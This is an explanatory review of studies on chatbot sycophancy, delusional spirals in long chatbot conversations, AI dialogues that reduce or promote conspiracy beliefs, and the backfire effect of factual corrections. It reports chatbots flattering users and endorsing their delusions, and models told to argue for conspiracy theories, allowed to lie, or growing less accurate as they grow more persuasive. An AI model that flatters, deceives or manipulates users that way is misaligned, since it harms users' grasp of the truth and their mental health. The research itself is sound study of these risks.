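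In this model, outside evidence weakens a firm belief as much as it weakens a tentative one. Ghosh and colleagues therefore show that people can recover if they keep responding to evidence, but not that people do keep responding to it. The strength of the feedback also depends partly on how much the user loves flattery, so this user is biased.

### Long conversations that ended in delusions

Chandra and colleagues wanted to explain reports of people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. According to PPC Land, they cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support organisation. They also cite users who began to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but still became more delusional.

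In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm. Another language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. But the study had no comparison group of people who received as much flattery without becoming delusional, so it cannot show that sycophancy caused the delusions.

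*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from 19 people and found that a chatbot's delusional messages helped predict what the user would write next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted. This fits the idea that users and chatbots reinforce each other, but it doesn't prove it, since an unmeasured factor, such as a change of topic, could affect both the user's and the chatbot's messages.

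The strongest influence in the data was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds of its next message endorsing a delusion. They raised the odds of the user's next message doing so by a factor of about 1.5. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, a sycophantic chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so a user who expresses doubt gets support for that doubt. A real chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier messages might keep supporting the delusion.

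Mehta and colleagues did not model how users reacted when a chatbot refused to endorse a delusion or corrected it, so their results don't show whether disagreement would have helped.

Chatbots may also behave worse as a conversation gets longer. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from real conversations of this kind and had newer models write replies at each point. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, was 15.6%, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations. Much of that fall came from the researchers having selected excerpts that contained harmful behaviour. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50.3%.

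The effect of length does not depend on that comparison. Every 100 earlier messages in a conversation raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. The simulation keeps the chatbot's sycophancy rate the same in every round, so it may understate the risk late in a long conversation.

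The simulated user's false belief also differs from a clinical delusion because the user would change their mind in response to conflicting evidence. Psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that do not change in response to such evidence. The simulation can therefore explain how a person might become certain of something false, but not why they would remain certain after hearing strong evidence against it.

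*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the user's own vulnerabilities. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, and isolated people have fewer chances to check their beliefs with others. The researchers also simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one of which played a user with some degree of paranoia. Paranoia in each copy's messages increased paranoia in the other's. No people took part, so the simulation is better evidence of how chatbots adapt to paranoid messages than of how human beliefs change.

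## Conversations in which an AI argues against a belief

Psychologists have often doubted that people who believe conspiracy theories respond to contrary evidence as the simulated users do. A common view is that believers ignore this evidence because the theories satisfy needs such as control or certainty.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't address each believer's own reasons. Someone who thinks the moon landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave will learn little from a general article about NASA, but an AI can answer the point about the flag.

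### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

In two experiments, US participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and wrote down the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a statement, and participants rated how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it at least 50.

The model then received each person's explanation and rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. The conversation lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated the same statement again. To allow for regression to the mean, a control group had a similar conversation about an unrelated topic.

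In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more after the conversation about the conspiracy theory than after the unrelated one (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). About 27% of the people who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of those who had the unrelated conversation.

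The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Average belief at two months was within 0.03 points of its level right after the conversation, with a confidence interval of about 2.3 points either way. Some people didn't return, but the effect would still be 12.7 points if all of them had gone back to their original belief. Participants also became slightly less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed with the AI.

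The effect was smaller among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world. Their belief fell by 5.8 points more than the control group's (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), so the true effect in this group could be close to zero or close to the overall average.

These estimates come from the original paper, which the researchers have since corrected. In 2026, *Science* alerted readers to possible problems with the paper. Phelan's notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Their updated data record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months.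 In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

### Removing the facts

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) altered one feature of the conversation at a time to find which part changes people's minds. The first of their two experiments had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, and the second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

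| Version of the conversation | Experiment | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | First | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | First | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | First | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | First | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | First | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | First | 3.8 |
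| Standard | Second | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | Second | 11.8 |
| Unrelated topic | Second | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Each comparison in the first experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was at least 6 or 7 points, so the other versions could still have differed from the standard one by several points.

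The AI without facts still told people that their theory was false. It then mostly used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking people to think about the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

Some of the 3.8-point fall may not have come from the AI, since the first experiment had no group that talked about something else. If belief would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as it did in the second experiment, the AI lowered it by about 9.5 points with facts and 2.4 points without them, so disagreement without facts had only a quarter of the effect. The confidence interval for the 3.8-point fall starts at 1.4 points, so disagreement without facts might have had almost no effect.

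However, the two conversations differed in more than their facts. If the appeals to feeling put some people off, a plain statement that the theory was wrong might have done better. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested such a statement on Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 US election. Across two experiments with 1,802 people, AI conversations that fact-checked each person's claim lowered confidence in it compared with both an unrelated conversation and a statement that the claim was incorrect. Tailoring the arguments to people's values made no significant difference.

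These results show that an AI can correct people's beliefs by disagreeing and giving evidence, but people may still give that evidence too little weight. The standard conversation in the first *Just the Facts* experiment lowered average belief from 80.5% to 69.6%. A user who followed Bayes' rule would change their belief this much if the evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 1/1.8, which seems weak for a conversation with 13 specific factual claims. If just five of those claims were independent and had a likelihood ratio of 1/1.5 each, belief should have fallen to about 35%.

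Nobody measured how strong the evidence was, and people who doubted the AI had reason to discount its claims. The experiments also had no group in which the AI supported people's conspiracy theories, so they can't show whether agreement would have had a larger effect.

### Persuasion on political issues

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concerned political attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models. The models argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

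In the last of the three experiments, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points compared with the control group. GPT-4.5 raised it by 10.5 points, and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1. Many participants already leaned toward the AI's position, so these averages understate how far people moved when the AI disagreed with them. Across all conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points for all participants and 15.2 points for those who had initially disagreed.

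If half the participants had initially disagreed, the other half would have moved by only 3.6 points. That gap is the opposite of what we would expect if people listened mainly to agreement. But people who already agreed had less room to move toward the AI, as with the slider in the study by Wu and colleagues.

A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, so a 10-point change would have shrunk to about 4 points. The fall in conspiracy beliefs faded less, perhaps because people keep hearing about taxes and immigration but rarely hear new arguments about an old conspiracy theory. Neither experiment tested that explanation, and the two differed in many other ways.

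Hackenburg and colleagues also found that facts mattered. They gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade people. Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, changing attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models given a basic instruction to be persuasive. Models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change. This is a correlation, and the strategies that produced more claims may also have been more persuasive for other reasons.

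In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had AI canvassers argue for candidates in the 2025 Canadian national and Polish presidential elections. According to Costello and colleagues, the canvassers became much less persuasive when they could not make factual claims. This result and the conspiracy experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers controlled whether the AI could use facts.

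### How these conversations differ from a short objection

An assistant that replies "I doubt that's right" gives the user much less information than the AI did in these experiments. The most important difference is probably how specific the evidence is. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked already expects most sources to call the theory false, so hearing it once more is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. In *Just the Facts*, the AI said that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. This gives the believer another explanation for why the flag stood out, which they had counted as evidence of a fake.

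A short reply can still contain such facts. When the researchers asked the AI for shorter replies, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about 18 claims of all kinds instead of 26. The shorter conversations lowered belief at least as much as the longer ones. But 588 words is still far more than a one-line objection, and the experiment didn't test how few facts would be enough.

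Having several turns helps, but one message can achieve most of the effect. Costello and colleagues estimate that a single message in their conspiracy experiment kept 79% of the full conversation's effect, with an uncertainty range from 58% to 101%. Hackenburg and colleagues report a similar result but emphasise the advantage of conversations, which were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive than one from GPT-4.5. The messages therefore achieved 71% and 66% of the conversations' effects, both within Costello and colleagues' range.

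It is less clear how much it matters that users first explain their reasons, because everyone in the conspiracy experiments did so and the AI received their explanations. To check whether writing the explanation had distorted the first rating, the researchers asked some people to rate their belief before writing it. Belief fell by about as much in that group. But the AI received that group's explanations too, so the check doesn't show whether belief would have fallen as much without them.

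On political issues, personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the user's initial rating and explanation of it, and trained others on data that included such explanations and demographic details. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the effect. However, users could mention their reasons in any conversation, so models that weren't given this information may have learned some of it anyway.

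Reasons may matter more for conspiracy theories, because two people can believe the same theory on different grounds. Researchers could test this by sending some believers a rebuttal of their own reasons and others an equally detailed rebuttal written for someone else who believes the same theory.

### Trust in the AI and warnings of bias

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 participants each hold a two-round conversation with GPT-4o about a belief they had described. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. The label made no significant difference to how far participants' belief fell, and neither did a more human-like style of writing. This suggests that people don't accept evidence from an AI just because they regard it as neutral.

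Not everyone believed the label. Of the participants told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described the other party in a way that clearly implied a person, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding people who had detected the AI didn't change the result.

Boissin and colleagues also tested the method on beliefs that experts reject but don't involve a conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific claims. Confidence in these fell by 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories. All participants talked to an AI that argued against their belief, so some of the 5 points could be regression to the mean. Participants also chose their own beliefs, and those without a conspiracy theory to report may have differed in other ways from those with one.

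The AI label may matter more on some topics. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduce such beliefs "despite being perceived as AI". When Costello and colleagues combined data from three experiments with 2,594 people, each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a further fall of about 2 points in belief. Yet among people whose trust was one standard deviation below the average, belief still fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group.

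That analysis did not manipulate trust, so some other difference between more and less trusting participants could explain why the more trusting ones changed their beliefs more. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed people's trust experimentally in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an issue such as rent control or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Before a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

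On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest warning, so the AI's apparent effect was 28% smaller. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the strongest one.

The warning may have reduced the AI's effect by somewhat more than 28%. Every group talked to ChatGPT about a misconception, so the 1.20-point fall includes any regression to the mean. If 0.20 points of that fall would have happened anyway, the AI's effect was 1.00 points and the warning removed 34% of it, which still leaves most of the effect.

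In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not significantly weaken its effect. The experiment was too small to rule out a 28% reduction, or about 3 points. A warning about an opposing party's influence may also worry people more than learning that the AI is trying to persuade them.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the AI, but did not find that these people became more dismissive. The researchers connect the extra arguing to motivated reasoning, but someone who has just learned that a source may be slanted also has good reason to question its claims.

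Tomaino and Jung (2026) found that people argue back less with an AI than with a person. If arguing back protects beliefs, an AI should be more persuasive than a human who presents the same evidence. Boissin and colleagues found no such advantage when they labeled the debater an AI for one group and an expert for the other. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how often they used the connecting words typical of arguments. The "expert" was really GPT-4o, and some participants suspected this, so the study only indirectly tests what would happen with a human debater.

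### Debates that hardened opinions

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports results that look less favourable to disagreement. In 600 short online debates, 900 participants argued with either another person or GPT-4 about questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received details about the participants, such as their age, education and political affiliation.

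When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. Without the details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over human opponents. These results compare opponents with each other, so they don't show whether participants moved towards their opponent's view. Between the start and end of the debate, opinions tended to move away from the opponent's side in every condition except the one with personalised GPT-4.

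Salvi and colleagues call this a backfire reaction, but their design doesn't show that disagreement caused it. They assigned sides at random, so many participants argued for a position they did not hold. Someone who opposed uniforms might have spent four minutes writing an opening argument for them, then defended it in two more rounds. If this person became less opposed to uniforms, that would count as hardening, even though they had moved away from their original opinion. Looking for arguments could have persuaded them, whatever their opponent wrote.

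A group that wrote the same arguments without an opponent would show how much of the change came from writing. If that group moved further toward its assigned side than the people who faced an opponent, the opponents' objections would have been persuasive.

GPT-4 also had little opportunity to present evidence in these debates. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages, whereas in the conspiracy experiments it wrote hundreds of words about the participant's own reasons.

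### Moving people toward false beliefs

An AI can use the same method to persuade people of something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Across several leading models, both kinds of conversation changed average belief substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for arguing against the theory.

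People also rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and talking to it increased their trust in AI. How helpful a conversation seems is therefore a poor guide to whether it made someone's beliefs more accurate.

The two directions differed in some respects. Arguing against the theory produced more large changes in belief than arguing for it, and a later correction could reverse the effect of arguing for it. Conversations against the theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while conversations in its favour had little effect on them.

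Models may also mislead people without being asked to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the political conversations in their study and rated 81% accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

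The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive methods would raise the average effect from 9.4 points to 15.9, and the number of factual claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.1. The inaccurate share of those claims would rise from 16% to nearly 30%, so a user would encounter between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. This suggests that users found false claims about as convincing as true ones, so they have little protection against being misled.

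GPT-4 Turbo was far more accurate in the original conspiracy experiments. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. Plenty of facts count against popular conspiracy theories, so the model had little need to invent evidence. A model that has to defend an assigned political position may have fewer good facts to use, particularly if it tries to fit more than 20 into one conversation.

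Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in experiments that telling an AI to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. An AI can still mislead people by selecting which true facts to present, as in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. This risk is probably greater for questions with balanced evidence than for conspiracy theories, which few true facts may seem to support.

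## Experiments that looked for the backfire effect

Salvi and colleagues called the hardening of opinions in their debates a backfire reaction. The term became popular after two rounds of experiments with American students in 2005 and 2006, which led many people to think that correcting a false belief is risky. If that were true, an assistant that agreed with a user's mistake might sometimes do less harm than one that objected.

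### A correction about Iraqi weapons

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, had 130 students read a mock news report in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war, citing a risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, picked at random, read a version with a correction reporting the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the US invaded, and no programme to make them.

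The students then rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion but that Saddam was able to "hide or destroy" them before US forces arrived. The table gives the share who agreed, along with the results of a 2006 experiment on tax cuts.

| Claim | Students | Agreed, no correction | Agreed, correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons (2005) | 33 conservatives | 32% | 64% |
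| Iraq had banned weapons (2005) | 97 others | 22% | 13% |
| Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue (2006) | 60 conservatives | 36% | 67% |
| Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue (2006) | 136 others | 31% | 28% |

The Iraq result depends on very few people. The percentages imply that either nine of 14 or seven of 11 conservatives who read the correction agreed with the statement. If about four had answered differently, there would have been no backfire. The 32-point difference has a margin of error of about 33 points, although the researchers' analysis, which used the full scale and all 130 students, was statistically significant.

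The wording may also have misled people. The correction mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy his known chemical weapons, and the statement also described him destroying weapons, though much later. A hurried reader could have taken the correction as support for the statement. That would explain the result only if conservatives were more likely than others to read it that way.

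In 2006, Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in a second round with 197 students. They shortened the correction and dropped the part of the statement about hiding or destroying weapons. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. The researchers suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the war, or that the simpler wording gave them less to argue with.

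The tax-cut correction did backfire. It pointed out that tax revenue had fallen from $2 trillion in 2000 to $1.8 trillion in 2003, a drop that a reader could blame on the 2001 recession instead of the tax cuts. Weak evidence like this might leave a belief unchanged, but it shouldn't strengthen it. Nyhan and Reifler proposed that people who argue hard against an unwelcome fact may think of so many points in their own favour that they end up more confident than before.

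A correction to the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on centrists and conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals. A fifth experiment, which the paper mentions only in a footnote, found no significant effect. Two of the five corrections backfired, both among conservatives.

### The search for other cases

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. According to a blog post of the same title by Flynn and Li, participants read a misleading statement by a politician, and the corrections came from neutral government data. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. The changes on the remaining issues were not statistically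 significant.

Poynter (2016) reported on an earlier version of the study, with 36 issues and 8,100 people. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and the effect disappeared when Wood and Porter simplified the wording. They had expected to find backfire, so a wish to debunk it is unlikely to explain their results. *Processing political misinformation* reports two further experiments, on claims by Donald Trump, in which belief stayed below its original level after an explanation.

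*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) tested the broader idea that evidence against people's opinions entrenches those opinions. Participants first gave their opinions, then saw randomly assigned evidence in a later survey. The experiments covered gun control (2,122 people), the minimum wage (1,169) and the death penalty (686). The last two counts come from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which leaves the paper's conclusions unchanged.

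Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the evidence. In the other, supporters of gun control favoured gun-control policies slightly more after seeing evidence against those policies, but the change was smaller than its standard error. When the researchers simply asked whether gun laws should be stricter, the same evidence lowered support in this group by about 7 percentage points.

The minimum-wage experiment also lets us compare agreement with disagreement. Participants watched two short videos and then said what the federal minimum wage should be. The table shows how far the average answer moved relative to the average among people who saw one video on each side.

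| Participants' initial view | Two videos for a higher minimum wage | Two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| Moderates | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| Supporters | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

Videos that contradicted people moved them about as far as videos that agreed with them. Opponents moved $0.60 after a video that contradicted them and $0.70 after one that agreed, while supporters moved $1.70 and $1.40. The standard errors are about $0.30, so either kind of video could have had a moderately larger effect. The videos also mentioned specific wages, which may have influenced the amounts people named.

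Averages cannot rule out backfire in some people, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge. If a correction lowered 90 people's belief by 5 points and raised ten people's by 5, the average would still fall by 4. Backfire in a minority should spread opinions out more, but they found no sign of this in their experiments on gun control and the death penalty. Opinions did spread out somewhat in the minimum-wage experiment, but this could also happen if everyone moved in the right direction by different amounts.

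### How unreliable questions imitate backfire

Random error in people's ratings can look like backfire, especially on subjects they have never thought about, such as whether Marmite is mostly made of meat. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. In two experiments, 388 and 532 people rated 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart. One group read corrections after the first ratings and the other did not.

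In the first experiment, people raised their belief by at least two points 12.7% of the time after reading a correction and 24.0% of the time without one, so corrections made such increases about half as common. Without a control group, about one correction in eight would have seemed to backfire. The second experiment gave a similar result, and no claim in either experiment showed significantly more increases with a correction than without one.

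The researchers then compared the claims, measuring each one's reliability by how closely the uncorrected group's two sets of ratings matched. Belief rose after a correction more often for claims with less reliable ratings, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73. It did not rise more often for claims that people considered important or had believed strongly, although backfire is supposed to be most likely for those.

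Swire-Thompson and colleagues also cite their earlier review, in which 81% of reported backfire effects came from studies that measured belief with a single question, although only half of all the measures in the review were single questions. Single questions are usually less reliable than several questions combined.

Nyhan and Reifler asked each student only once and compared separate groups, so random error can't explain their result in quite the same way. But noisy answers from a dozen or so people can easily make two groups differ by chance. A chance difference becomes more likely when researchers test many subgroups, and every backfire that Swire-Thompson and colleagues knew of among people defending their worldview had appeared in a subgroup analysis. Even if a correction had no effect on anyone, 20 independent subgroup tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 40% chance of producing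 at least one significant backfire.

Another theory is that denying a false claim can backfire by making the claim more familiar. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* tested this with several questions for each outcome and failed to reproduce an earlier backfire result. One group saw a list of myths labelled as myths, without the facts, which is close to disagreement without reasons. The researchers chose this format because they thought it was especially likely to backfire.

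### Findings that point the other way

Bail, Argyle and colleagues offered Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter $11 to follow an automated account for a month (*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, 2018). Each day the account reposted 24 messages from politicians, media organisations and others on the opposing side. Compared with a control group, Republicans became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval about 0.03 to 0.21). Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which was not statistically significant.

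Bail and colleagues also estimate a much larger shift, of 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every question about the messages. They get this figure by attributing the whole group's shift to those 53 people. Others who followed the account also saw its messages, so 0.60 is probably too high.

The experiment is good evidence that a stream of messages from political opponents can move some people further from those opponents' views, but the researchers say they did not design it to test factual corrections. They could not identify the cause, and reading more about politics of any kind might have had the same effect. An assistant that answers a user's specific claim with evidence is more like a fact-check than like a month of posts by rival politicians.

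Corrections about vaccines are a different kind of exception, because they can make some people less willing to vaccinate even if they don't strengthen the false belief. Guess and Coppock cite a 2014 experiment by Nyhan and colleagues that found this effect in people who were already wary of vaccines. Nyhan and Reifler found the same in 2015.

Researchers still report backfire from other methods. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* describes a 2026 study of short videos that teach people to recognise manipulation but do not correct particular claims. The videos made some viewers less confident that they could detect manipulation and more willing to share certain manipulative posts, though these effects were mostly small.

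### Corrections work, then fade

Nyhan no longer thinks the backfire effect explains why false beliefs survive. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he calls the effect "extremely rare in practice" and says the media exaggerated the 2010 paper's findings. He thinks false beliefs survive because the effects of corrections fade, corrections often don't reach the people who need them, and politicians keep repeating the false claims. For example, more Americans accepted that Barack Obama was born in the US after he released his birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level.

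Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, measured this fading with 17,681 people in the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. Seeing a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points out of 100, and adding a fact-check lowered belief by 10.5 points. None of the fact-checks backfired. When a fact-check rebutted a claim that suited Democrats, they changed their beliefs more than Republicans did, even though the correction was less welcome to Democrats.

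People who saw both the claim and the fact-check initially differed from people who saw neither by only about 6 points. A week later, 66% of this effect remained (roughly 4 points), and after more than two weeks, 50% remained (roughly 3 points). Coppock and colleagues also cite two studies, one in three countries and one in ten, in which about 40% of the effect remained after two weeks, and a study on COVID-19 in which the effect did not last.

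Some corrections last longer. Conspiracy beliefs fell after conversations with an AI, and the drop had hardly faded after two months. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), 871 Republicans received either accurate information about US elections or general political information just before the 2024 vote. The election information raised their trust in elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect persisted two weeks later.

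However, correcting one claim may not change related beliefs. Carey (2024) found that fact-checks of fraud claims about Arizona's 2022 election for governor reduced belief in those claims, but found no evidence that the fact-checks changed people's views on how common fraud is or their confidence in US elections.

### Corrected facts and unchanged attitudes

Coppock and colleagues found that the fact-checks they tested changed feelings about the politicians and groups involved by less than a quarter of a point out of 100. They cite a similar result from 2019, in which Trump's supporters accepted a correction to one of his claims but didn't like him any less.

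Evidence changed attitudes more in Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment, but still less than it changed factual beliefs. Participants read two fictitious research reports on whether executions deter crime. Belief in deterrence was about one point higher on a seven-point scale among those who read two reports supporting it than among those who read two reports against it. This difference was similar for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty was higher by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

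Such a gap need not be irrational. Someone who thinks the state should never kill has no reason to change their mind on learning that executions deter crime. Similarly, one false statement may be a small part of what a voter knows about a politician. But Nyhan also describes less reasonable cases, in which people accept a fact and then protect their opinion by blaming the other party for it or by distrusting its source.

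### When an assistant should object

Fear of backfire is a poor reason for an assistant to withhold a correction. An objection that fails to change a user's mind has not backfired. A few users may react badly, but an assistant that can't identify them in advance has to go by the average effect, and corrections nearly always make factual beliefs more accurate on average. Most of this evidence comes from corrections that gave reasons, so it supports backing up a disagreement with evidence more than just saying "that's wrong".

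An assistant may also reach people whom fact-checkers miss. Nyhan reports that only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election also read the fact-check. Reifler, working with Nyhan and others, later found that even Trump's supporters changed their views when shown fact-checks of claims of fraud in the 2020 election, but that most people came across little material on the subject. An assistant can correct a user as soon as they repeat a false claim, though it may have to repeat the correction if the effect fades.

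A better reason for holding back is that the assistant may be wrong. An assistant that is unsure of its facts should say how unsure it is.

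## Experiments in which opposite sides move the same way

A correction that doesn't backfire could still move the people it contradicts less than the people whose views it supports. Researchers can test this by giving both groups the same message and comparing how far each one moves. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) draws on 23 survey experiments about subjects such as immigration, free trade and the minimum wage, and concludes that people on opposite sides of an issue usually move in the same direction and by similar amounts.

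### One message, two audiences

In a typical experiment, researchers record whether each person supports or opposes a policy, pick some people at random to read a message, and then ask everyone for their opinion. The message's effect on each side is the difference in average opinion between those on that side who read it and those who didn't.

Suppose the message argues for a policy, and people rate their support for it from 0 to 100. These numbers are invented.

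| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Opponents | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| Gap between them | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The message agrees with the supporters and disagrees with the opponents, yet it moves both groups 5 points the same way, so they remain 40 points apart. If people listened only to agreement, the opponents would have stayed at 30 and the gap would have grown to 45. If the message had backfired among opponents and pushed them to 25, the gap would have been 50. Someone who looked only at the gap might wrongly conclude that nobody had listened.

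This design is directly relevant to the claim that agreement changes people's beliefs and disagreement doesn't, because both groups read the same words. In most of the AI experiments, agreeing and disagreeing chatbots said different things, so one may have offered better evidence. The same words can still be stronger evidence to one group than to the other, because supporters have probably heard more of the arguments before.

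Coppock estimates that the typical effect of an opinion article, video advertisement or summary of a scientific finding is about 5 percentage points. Ten days later, between a third and a half of the effect remains, or roughly 2 points. In the one experiment that followed people for 30 days, the effect showed no further decline after the tenth day.

### An article in favour of a flat tax

Coppock distinguishes two versions of the parallel hypothesis. The weak version is that no group moves away from the message, and the strong version is that every group moves by exactly the same amount. Coppock defends the weak version and accepts that the strong one is sometimes false, but says the differences between groups are rarely large enough to matter politically. Those differences still matter when asking whether disagreement has less effect than agreement.

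In an experiment by Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby, some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul, who wanted a single income tax rate of 14.5%. The participants were 860 paid online workers and 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists. The table shows how much the article raised support for a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants | Right after reading | Ten days later |
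|---|---|---|
| Online workers, Republicans | +1.13 | +0.91 |
| Online workers, Democrats | +0.54 | +0.32 |
| Policy professionals, Republicans | +0.52 | +0.18 |
| Policy professionals, Democrats | +0.29 | +0.13 |

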